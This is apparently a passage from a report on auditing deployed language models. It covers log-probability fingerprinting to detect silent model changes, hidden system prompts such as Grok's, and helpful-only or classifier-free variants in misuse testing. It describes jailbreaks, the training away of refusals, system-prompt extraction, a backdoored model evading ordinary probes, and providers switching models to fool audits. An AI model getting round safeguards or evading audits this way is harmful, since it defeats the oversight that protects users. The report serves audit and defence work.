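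LogitTilt might also help supply the missing proposal distribution for importance sampling. Angell and colleagues leave to future work a version that needs only prefilling and output logits, and LogitTilt works with roughly that access. Because the tester computes the tilted distribution, they know each reply's exact probability under it and the ratio of that to its original probability. The tester would have to remove the floor on unlikely tokens, since it makes some harmful replies impossible to draw and would bias the estimate downwards. In Skapars and Manino's comparison, however, the harmful replies that ordinary sampling eventually found were no more probable under the tilted distribution than the replies it had drawn earlier. The tilt therefore seems to favour some harmful replies and neglect others, which can make importance weights unreliable.

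## How can an auditor tell whether the tested model is the one the public uses?

A test result describes the model the tester queried. The public may be using a different one, because providers retrain models, compress them to save money and change the software around them, often without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

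A service can also answer different requests with different models. When Fable 5 launched, a less capable model answered some requests about advanced AI development, and users could learn of the switch only from a 319-page safety document. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within days and made the switch visible. For the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a switch happens, the apps label the response with the model that wrote it. They then stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A tester who asks one hacking question early in a long session and overlooks the label could attribute the next fifty answers to the wrong model.

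### Comparing replies

An auditor who has only text can collect replies from two sources and test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. If replies from the same source match more often than replies from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the sources differ.

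With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, this test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (its median power was 77.4 per cent). The alterations were watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

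That study had a trusted reference because anyone can download Llama. With a closed model, an outsider can only compare the service's current behavior with its earlier behavior, or compare a test version with the public one.

### Log-probabilities as a fingerprint

Log-probabilities make such comparisons far cheaper, because a single token comes with several precise numbers. Fine-tuning or compression usually changes weights throughout a model, so it shifts those numbers even for a prompt unrelated to the change. The difficulty is that they also fluctuate between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

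1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the top alternatives, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this, for example ten times, and do the same at a later date or with the other version.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each batch, and take the mean absolute difference between the batches.
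5. Shuffle all the responses into two random batches many times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

With m tokens and batch averages a(i) and b(i), the statistic in step 4 is

S = (1/m) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.42 and −2.45 in the first batch and −0.52, −1.30 and −2.33 in the second. Each average differs by 0.12 between batches, so S is 0.12. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference that large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

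To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. The smallest change they could reliably detect was one step of fine-tuning on one example. They could also detect when about one weight in a thousand had been removed, whereas the test by Gao and colleagues needed half to be removed. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was harder for every method to detect. In one small model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step.

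The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a changed model as more different than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). Costs are for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the service must return | AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
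| Repeating 100 algebra questions | Short answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Tied-token prompts (later study, different set of models) | One token of text | 0.9 | $2.20 |

Log-probability tracking was about a thousand times cheaper than model equality testing. Its overall lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them confirmed. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

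### Text-only tests catch up

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, removes much of the cost advantage. Its method uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, but these prompts give different ones because of rounding and other noise in the computation. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. To find such prompts, the researchers send many one-token inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer.

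The gap in price is also smaller than it looks in the table. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting two batches of ten responses to compare takes most of a day. The $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour, with five prompts sent three times each.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, and the method failed on two where the provider hid the model's reasoning, because the model's first token was not visible. Developers of many leading models hide the reasoning and withhold log-probabilities, so neither cheap method works on those models without the developer's help.

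### What an alarm means

Neither method identifies the cause of a change, because a new graphics chip, a revised system prompt and a retrained model can all trigger the same alert. But even an infrastructure fault can matter to users. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that bugs in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and that at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

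Comparisons with a reference model can also produce false accusations. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a system prompt added by the provider can change the text so much that a test wrongly indicates a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes legitimate differences in settings from substitution by looking at individual replies. A difference in settings shifts all the replies somewhat, while a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model produces a few replies that look very unlikely under the advertised one. The auditor therefore needs a way to measure how likely the advertised model is to produce a given text.

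### Tracing a model's ancestry

If a company builds a product on a model that others have already audited, a regulator may want to confirm only that the product descends from that model, not that the two match exactly. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, studied this problem for an auditor who cannot choose the prompts and sees one log-probability per generated token. Their method, which requires no training, uses a gap in the likelihood of whole sequences to distinguish descendants of a known model from other models in the same family.

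The test's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across 182 variants in six families. An AUROC of 0.85 means the test ranks an unrelated model above a true descendant about one time in seven. The test could not identify which descendant was in use or reconstruct the family tree, and it failed when the system prompt was adversarial. Kim and Lee therefore recommend it for triage rather than as proof for enforcement.

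Their signal disappeared without log-probabilities, but comparing texts still worked when the auditor knew the prompts. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* uses text alone. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derived. Identifying the exact line of descent seems to need more access. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the verifier can score any supplied text under every model and knows which tasks developers might have trained the models on.

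A test of ancestry cannot distinguish between models descended from the same base model. This is a serious limitation when auditing a helpful-only model, because it and the public model usually share a base model and would both pass the test.

### Variants that differ by design

A fingerprint can show different things about a variant without safeguards, depending on what the developer removed. Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so both versions should give the same log-probabilities, within the usual noise, for any request the classifier doesn't block, as long as the system prompt is the same. An auditor could use this to test the claim in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the two share identical weights, but Anthropic would need to provide the log-probabilities.

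A helpful-only model has different weights from the public model, so a test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will detect a difference. The test cannot show whether the two models differ only in their refusals or also in their ability at biology. The size of the difference is not enough to tell either. When Gao and colleagues compared the distance between versions with the gap in their scores on a programming test, the distance explained only 39 per cent of the variation in the gap. Two versions can word their replies very differently and still solve the same number of problems.

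It would help if the developer documented which saved copy of the weights the tested and public versions came from, what training each has had since, and which system prompt and filters were active during the test. Anthropic's card supplies part of this. It says which configuration each evaluation used, and that external testers may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. But it also says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards, while its summary says the model has "more permissive safeguards" and refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A reader could easily confuse Mythos 5.1 with the helpful-only version.

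An auditor has to trust a developer's statement about a model's lineage unless someone can check it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* proposes protocols that would let a developer prove what data produced a set of weights, for example by committing in advance to the random seed used in training.

The auditor can also give both versions the same harmless tasks. Suppose they get the same overall score on 1,000 ordinary biology questions, but on 100 of those questions only one version is right. The standard error of the difference in scores is √(0.1/1,000), or one percentage point, so the auditor can rule out a gap of more than about two points. This is decent evidence that removing refusals did not damage the model's general knowledge of biology, but weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge, which the public version will not show.

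The tasks must be ones that neither version refuses or diverts, because refusals and diversions can greatly change the scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers scored Fable 5 at 93.18 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but at 55.56 per cent when they counted refusals as failures. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and about the same as the older Opus 4.8 where they did.

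Finally, the provider can sign a statement that the tested variant corresponds to a particular release. Some video-generation services already sign their files with the name of the model. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) checked 187 such files from one vendor, and every signature was valid and named the model the customer had ordered. Such a signature shows what the vendor claims, but cannot prove which weights ran or how much the vendor had compressed them.

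A useful attestation would identify the weights of the tested and public models by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. It would also list every known difference between the two versions and commit the provider to reporting later updates. The hash identifies a file but doesn't prove that the servers use it. *Trust from afar* proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical guarantee that a response came from a particular model, without revealing its weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues considered such proofs too computationally demanding for high-performance services, because one system took several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

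### If the provider returns false probabilities

A provider that wanted to hide a model change could store the old log-probabilities for the prompt "x" and keep returning them. It could also recognise monitoring requests and send them to the old model. An auditor can make both harder by sending longer, more varied prompts from ordinary customer accounts, though these prompts cost more.

The auditor can also check the reported probabilities against sampled text. If the service reports a probability of 67 per cent for "bleach", the word should appear in about 268 of 400 samples at a temperature of 1. If it appears in only 200, the shortfall is about seven standard errors, so either the reported probability is wrong or the service samples by some undisclosed rule. This check works only for common tokens. Methods for estimating rare behaviour depend on probabilities far too small to check by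 sampling, but the auditor can at least check that these are consistent, for instance that a passage gets the same total log-probability when submitted whole and token by token.

These checks catch invented numbers, but not a provider that runs a different model during the audit and truthfully reports that model's probabilities. The text and the probabilities would agree because both come from the substitute. In experiments with GPT-2, *Trust from afar* exposed one such switching system with a single mixed set of prompts, after the system had passed a test made of repeated tokens. A model with a hidden backdoor passed every ordinary set of prompts and failed only on probes designed around its trigger. The paper concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out a switch made for the audit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers that claim to offer well-known models, similarly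 cautions that passing a model equality test covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the reseller serves the real model.

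## What does it add to read, remove or replace the system prompt?

Two services that run the same model weights can behave differently because each puts its own instructions before the user's message. Those instructions may come from several companies. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the model's developer writes a first layer, the business deploying the model appends a second, and the user adds a question. Each party normally sees only what it wrote. If an assistant starts to treat some customers worse than others, the business cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, the developer's, or the combination of the two.

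An auditor might read the deployed system prompt, run the model without it, or run the model with a different one. A developer may grant permission for one of these without the others.

An auditor who reads the system prompt can see whether it asks for a behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 included a passage allowing Claude to insist on being treated with dignity, and not to apologise, when a user is insulting. Simon Willison, who collects system prompts on his blog, recorded the passage. A researcher who had not read it and saw Claude stand up for itself in the app might have attributed this to training alone. Prohibitions can also reveal a model's habits. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding agent, Codex, forbade any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless clearly relevant. OpenAI would hardly have written this unless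 the model tended to mention them, a habit that someone testing only the finished product could easily have missed.

Running the model without the system prompt shows how it behaves without those instructions. This matters for propensity evaluations, because a tendency that one sentence suppresses may return in any product that lacks the sentence. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for its maker's. The company added a line to the prompt asking for independent analysis. A business using Grok 4 with its own prompt would have had this fix only if xAI also added the line there.

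An auditor who writes a new system prompt can see how the model behaves for other deployers, including malicious ones. For example, the auditor can instruct the model to play down losses, as a fraudulent investment firm might, and count how often it complies. Customers who use a released model through the developer's programming interface (API) can already write their own system prompts, as can the auditors in the AuditBench experiments, which a later section covers.

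### A refused chemistry question

Suppose the hardware chain's assistant declines to say which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The model may not know, it may have been trained to refuse, or the system prompt may forbid the subject. For simplicity, assume that the developer has switched off the classifiers.

The auditor asks the question 100 times with the deployed prompt, 100 times with no prompt, and 100 times with a new prompt that presents the assistant as a training tool for poison-control staff. These invented results show how to interpret the comparison:

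| Deployed prompt | No prompt | Auditor's prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 refusals, 3 correct | 6 refusals, 94 correct | 4 refusals, 96 correct | The chain's instructions |
| 98 refusals, 2 correct | 95 refusals, 5 correct | 19 refusals, 81 correct | Refusal training, which gives way when the context seems legitimate |
| 100 refusals | 10 refusals, 90 wrong | 8 refusals, 92 wrong | Inability, which the chain's instructions had hidden |
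| 100 refusals | 100 refusals | 100 refusals | Refusal training, with or without inability |

In the last row, removing the prompt has ruled out the chain's instructions as the only cause of the refusals, but a model that always refuses gives no evidence about its knowledge. The auditor can ask harmless questions that draw on the same chemistry, or test more directly with a helpful-only model, which the next section covers.

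If the developer lets the auditor score supplied text, a single refusal y can also be compared under both conditions. With s for the system prompt and x for the question, the prompt's contribution is

log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

If this difference is −1 − (−7) = 6, the prompt makes that exact refusal about 400 times as likely. The auditor still needs the counts, because the model could word a refusal differently.

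Finding which line of the system prompt is responsible for a behaviour takes more runs. The usual method, ablation, is to delete one line at a time and repeat the test. A 12-line prompt then needs 13 versions, including the original, whereas trying every combination of lines would need 4,096. Ablation fails if two lines are each enough to cause the behaviour, because deleting either one changes nothing. It also needs many replies per version. With 100 replies each, a fall in refusals from 20 to 10 per cent is only two standard errors, and a difference that large could well appear by chance in one of the twelve comparisons.

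### When an empty system prompt is not empty

These comparisons assume the auditor knows everything the model received. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt of his own. The model returned the correct date, which it could not have learned in training. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it still gave the date, now in French, so his instructions had not replaced the hidden text that supplied the date.

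Another user extracted what appeared to be a longer hidden prompt, which included a default setting for how wordy answers should be. Willison could not confirm that text. The date test is better evidence, but it shows only that OpenAI was inserting something. xAI has made the practice public by publishing prefixes that it injects for Grok models served through the API.

An auditor who leaves the system prompt blank may therefore have removed only the deployer's layer. For the "no prompt" column in the table to be accurate, the developer has to remove its own layer too, or at least supply the exact text that reached the model.

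Removing the entire prompt has its own drawback, because it also removes facts. In August 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 included a notice that the company had suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls, that it had restored access on 1 July, and that these events came after the model's training data ends. Without that notice or a way to search, Claude might well deny that the suspension happened, and a tester could mistake its ignorance for dishonesty.

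### How much a prompt can change

In the forecasting study by Jones and colleagues, described earlier, changing only the system prompt changed how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a misaligned action. The prompts were ordinary job descriptions rather than attacks, so an auditor who tests a model under one of them learns little about how it behaves under the prompt that makes misaligned actions most likely.

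Neumann and colleagues tested whether a model's bias depends on where in the prompt a fact about its user appears. They gave six commercial models, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 50 descriptions of people that covered ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, sex and sexuality. In one condition, the system prompt stated that the model was talking to, for example, a socialist. In another, the user's message began with "I am a socialist". The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative the text was.

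For each described group j, the researchers took the gap between the audience i that got the most negative text and the one that got the least negative:

B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j)

If a description of centrists scores 0.7 for one audience and 0.1 for another, with every other audience in between, B is 0.6. The model's bias in that condition is the average of B over all the groups. The table shows how much higher this bias was when the identity was in the system prompt.

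| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who claim to be moderate but actually preserve inequality. When the user gave the same identity in the chat, the model wrote that centrists draw ideas from both left and right.

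In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 situations, such as an organ transplant list. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For four cases without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by six. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D and imitated dialect in its answer. When the user's message gave the identity instead, it ranked them A, B, C, D and wrote in ordinary prose. Only B and C changed places, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Across all the scenarios, explicit identities moved rankings further from the baseline when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku.

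The design doesn't isolate placement as cleanly as the paper suggests, so the figures are a poor estimate of what placement alone does. The system-prompt version also instructed the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity". The user's version had no such instruction, which may explain some of the gap. Measure B also depends on the two most extreme audiences out of 50, which exaggerates the effect of a single odd reply.

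They matter less to an auditor, who wants to know what hidden text of either kind can do. Suppose a company stores its customers' political views and inserts them into the system prompt with a similar instruction. An auditor who typed "I am a socialist" into the chat window would get the even-handed description of centrists, while the company's socialist customers would get the hostile one.

### Grok in May and July 2025

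Two of the Grok incidents from the previous section show how an auditor might use the prompt to explain a failure. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reports that on 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok for a player's statistics, and Grok answered, then began to discuss attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Anyone could see from the replies that something was wrong, but more samples would not have shown whether the cause was faulty training, a bad search result or an instruction.

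xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, gave the answer. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. In this case, reading the prompt would have been enough. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

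The July failure was harder to diagnose. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting from users. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot late on 7 July restored obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and blamed three lines. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and told it to write engaging, human-like replies. xAI said these lines led the bot to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

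None of the three lines is an instruction to produce antisemitic output, so an auditor who read them might have approved them. xAI had to remove them to connect them with the behaviour. It did not publish how often the behaviour occurred in its ablations, and a company in its position has an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than the model. Willison relays an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking that a tweak to the system prompt does not push other companies' models into this kind of output. If he is right, the model also contributed to the behaviour. An auditor could check by giving the same three lines to several models and comparing the results.

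The episode also showed that voluntarily published prompts can be incomplete. Before xAI explained what had happened, Willison read the prompt on GitHub and guessed that the cause was a line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to automate publication.

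### Who publishes system prompts

Few companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of nine AI companies, credits only Anthropic and xAI with disclosing the prompts of their deployed models. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. The two accounts may differ because of how they count xAI, whose repository had last changed in December 2025.

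Anthropic has published its system prompts since August 2024 and logs the changes. Its *System Prompts* page covers the Claude website and phone apps but not the API. It also omits the descriptions of the model's tools, such as search. Those descriptions are part of the model's input, so an auditor who rebuilt the app from the published text would be testing a slightly different system.

A company's openness about its chat product's system prompt is a poor guide to its openness about its other products, such as coding agents. Mistral released the source code of its Vibe agent, with the prompts in separate, readable files, and OpenAI's Codex instructions are open enough that Willison could quote them. Anthropic's Claude Code is closed source, so Willison had to intercept its prompt.

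Governments have begun to treat the system prompt as something vendors can disclose. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles meant to keep ideological bias out of the language models that agencies buy. It allows vendors to disclose their system prompts as one way to be open about ideological judgements built into a model. The White House's Office of Management and Budget implemented the order in a December memo to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

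According to Lawfare's summary, the memo allows agencies to request system prompts and details of safety filters only for certain uses. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The rules apply to new purchases, and to existing contracts as far as practicable. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

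The memo also acknowledges, in a passage quoted by GovExec (2025), that the information available depends on how close the vendor is to the original developer. A reseller that has built a product on someone else's model can disclose the layer of the system prompt it wrote, but may never have seen the one beneath. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers instead, and those that sign it agree to include the system prompt in the report they prepare on each model.

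### The case for secrecy

Developers' main reasons to keep prompts private are commercial advantage and security. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it, from system instructions written with teachers and other specialists. A competitor with the text could quickly copy much of the feature. An attacker who reads a prompt that permits a dangerous topic for licensed professionals, for instance, learns which profession to claim.

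Secrecy protects these interests imperfectly, because models often reveal their prompts. Willison asked ChatGPT for the study-mode instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. Such a copy is good enough for an attacker, who needs only an approximate version and loses little if an attempt fails.

An auditor needs the exact text of the system prompt, and asking the model for it cannot guarantee that. Neumann and colleagues point out that some prompts instruct the model not to disclose them, so its answers about them are unreliable. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4, refused to show its prompt. Others then seemed to obtain the text, and suggested that a display fault had hidden it. Willison added that the model might instead have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt on the web, and concluded that outsiders had no way to tell.

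Showing auditors the system prompt in confidence addresses most of the reasons for keeping it secret. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that leaked deployment details could expose trade secrets and help attackers, yet they include the system prompt in even the most limited package of information for evaluators. They suggest safeguards used in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, also favour time-limited access on a need-to-know basis. These controls are easy to apply to a prompt, because an auditor can read it on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

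Confidential disclosure is less useful for catching sudden changes. In February 2025, several X users spotted a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction after people pointed it out. Users could find it because xAI let them see the prompt. An auditor who inspected the prompt once before release would have missed this change, the one in May and the one that lasted 16 hours in July. To catch such changes, the developer would have to give auditors a dated log of every prompt it deploys, generated by the system that deploys them.

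## What do helpful-only models and disabled filters add to misuse evaluations?

If a model refuses every request, whatever the system prompt, the auditor still does not know whether it could have answered. The developer can help by switching off the safety classifiers around the model, supplying a helpful-only model, or both.

### How developers make the variants

Language models first learn to predict text, and further training then turns them into assistants. One way to make a helpful-only model is to leave refusal training out of the second stage. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate human judgements of which replies were more helpful and which were more harmful. They trained some early helpful-only models on the helpfulness judgements alone, to study how far helpfulness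 and harmlessness conflict. Developers have since adopted such models for misuse evaluations.

The other way is to further train a model that has already learned to refuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, shortly before the company published the model's weights. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward, and rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals of such requests fell to nearly zero. With mild tuning, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

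Developers do not always make clear how thoroughly they have removed refusals from a helpful-only model. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic variously describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, having its harmlessness safeguards removed, and having had "reduced harmlessness training". A version that had some harmlessness training may still refuse some requests.

Switching off classifiers requires no training. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, for example, work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations and flags anything related to hacking, and a separate language model then helps decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic can run the model without either stage.

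A model with its classifiers off keeps its refusal training and usually declines plainly malicious requests. Without classifiers, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of attempts to get it to carry out 61 malicious coding requests, such as creating malware, and 86 per cent of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. The system prompt can add further protection. On single harmful requests, again without classifiers, 5.3 per cent of replies assisted with the harm when there was no system prompt, compared with 0.5 per cent in Anthropic's chat app, which has one. If a report describes a model only as having "safeguards off", readers therefore can't tell whether it had refusal training or which system prompt it received.

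### Telling inability from refusal

One test in the OpenAI study shows how misleading a refusal can be. Gryphon Free Response is a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20 per cent. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

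An auditor can tell the two explanations apart by asking several versions of the system the same questions. The figures below are invented, for a test of 100 questions about dangerous biology with one attempt at each and the same system prompt throughout.

| Version | Blocked by a classifier | Refused by the model | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public system | 78 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
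| Same model, classifiers off | 0 | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | 0 | 2 | 35 | 63 |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers on | 88 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The helpful-only model answers 63 questions correctly without classifiers, which is the best estimate here of what the model can do. Refusal training reduces the number of correct answers by 43, to 20. The classifiers block another 16, leaving 4 available to the public.

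The classifiers stopped only 16 correct answers, against 43 for refusal training, because the model was already refusing most of the questions, so the difference doesn't show that they are the weaker safeguard. When the auditor puts the same classifiers in front of the helpful-only model, they stop 56 of the 63 correct answers, and restoring refusal training would stop only 3 more. The total is 59 in either order, but the number attributed to each safeguard depends on which one the auditor adds first. An auditor who tests only the first three versions cannot see that the two safeguards stop many of the same answers.

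The rows also correspond to different ways the safeguards might fail. If an attacker gets past the classifiers but not the refusals, the relevant number is 20. If the attacker gets past the refusals but not the classifiers, it is 7. If both fail, or if someone steals the weights, it is 63.

A tester without a helpful-only model cannot reliably correct for refusals by scoring only the questions the ordinary model answered. With the classifiers off, the ordinary model answered 28 questions and got 20 right, or 71 per cent, which is higher than the helpful-only model's 63 per cent. But the questions it answered may be easier or less dangerous than those it refused. This could bias the score in either direction, and the tester cannot measure the bias from the ordinary model alone.

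Some replies are hard to assign to a single column. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. Counting such replies as refusals makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. The 35 wrong answers are also ambiguous because a model might answer wrongly on purpose. In most cases, though, the simpler explanation is that it does not know the answer.

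### Why measure an ability the public cannot reach?

The 63 would matter little if safeguards were perfect, but by December 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a helpful-only model's score is a reasonable guide to what a successful attacker would get. Some jailbreaks were much harder to find than others. In tests of biological safeguards on two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. The better safeguards slowed the attack but did little to reduce what the expert obtained.

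Stolen or published weights are a worse case, because anyone who has them can run the model without classifiers. UK AISI says that basic techniques can also remove trained-in refusals cheaply, and that the developer cannot fix a copy it no longer hosts. In that case, the score with classifiers off would greatly understate the danger, and the helpful-only score would be the right one to use.

Developers also need to measure a model's capability without safeguards to decide how strong those safeguards should be. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic still applied the expanded biology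 safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. Anthropic could not have learned whether it needed these safeguards by testing the public system, which already had them.

### Which versions the developers tested

Anthropic and OpenAI have used different model versions in biology and cybersecurity evaluations. For Google DeepMind in 2025, the main evidence here is the Future of Life Institute's comparison of how companies try to draw out their models' full abilities. The table combines that comparison with the companies' own documents.

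| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Earlier helpful-only version for expert testing and some automated tests, final version for the rest | Final version, classifiers off |
| OpenAI o3 (2025), as a comparison for gpt-oss | Helpful-only version | Ordinary production version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Helpful-only versions | No helpful-only version listed |
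| GPT-5 (2025) | Helpful-only versions for some tests, which OpenAI did not identify | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | No helpful-only version listed | No helpful-only version listed |

The Institute credited Google DeepMind with other efforts, including specialised tools, repeated attempts and prompts written to get better answers. Its list covers only what companies reported, so Google DeepMind may have used a helpful-only model without saying so. Outside testers can receive such models too. In its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US standards agency NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

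The split between biology and cybersecurity has a practical reason. Wallace and colleagues found that the production version of o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of the time on their hacking tests, so a helpful-only version would have made almost no difference. With its classifiers off, Mythos 5.1 refused nine in ten malicious coding requests, yet it still wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already patched those flaws, and the model may have treated the work as ordinary security research.

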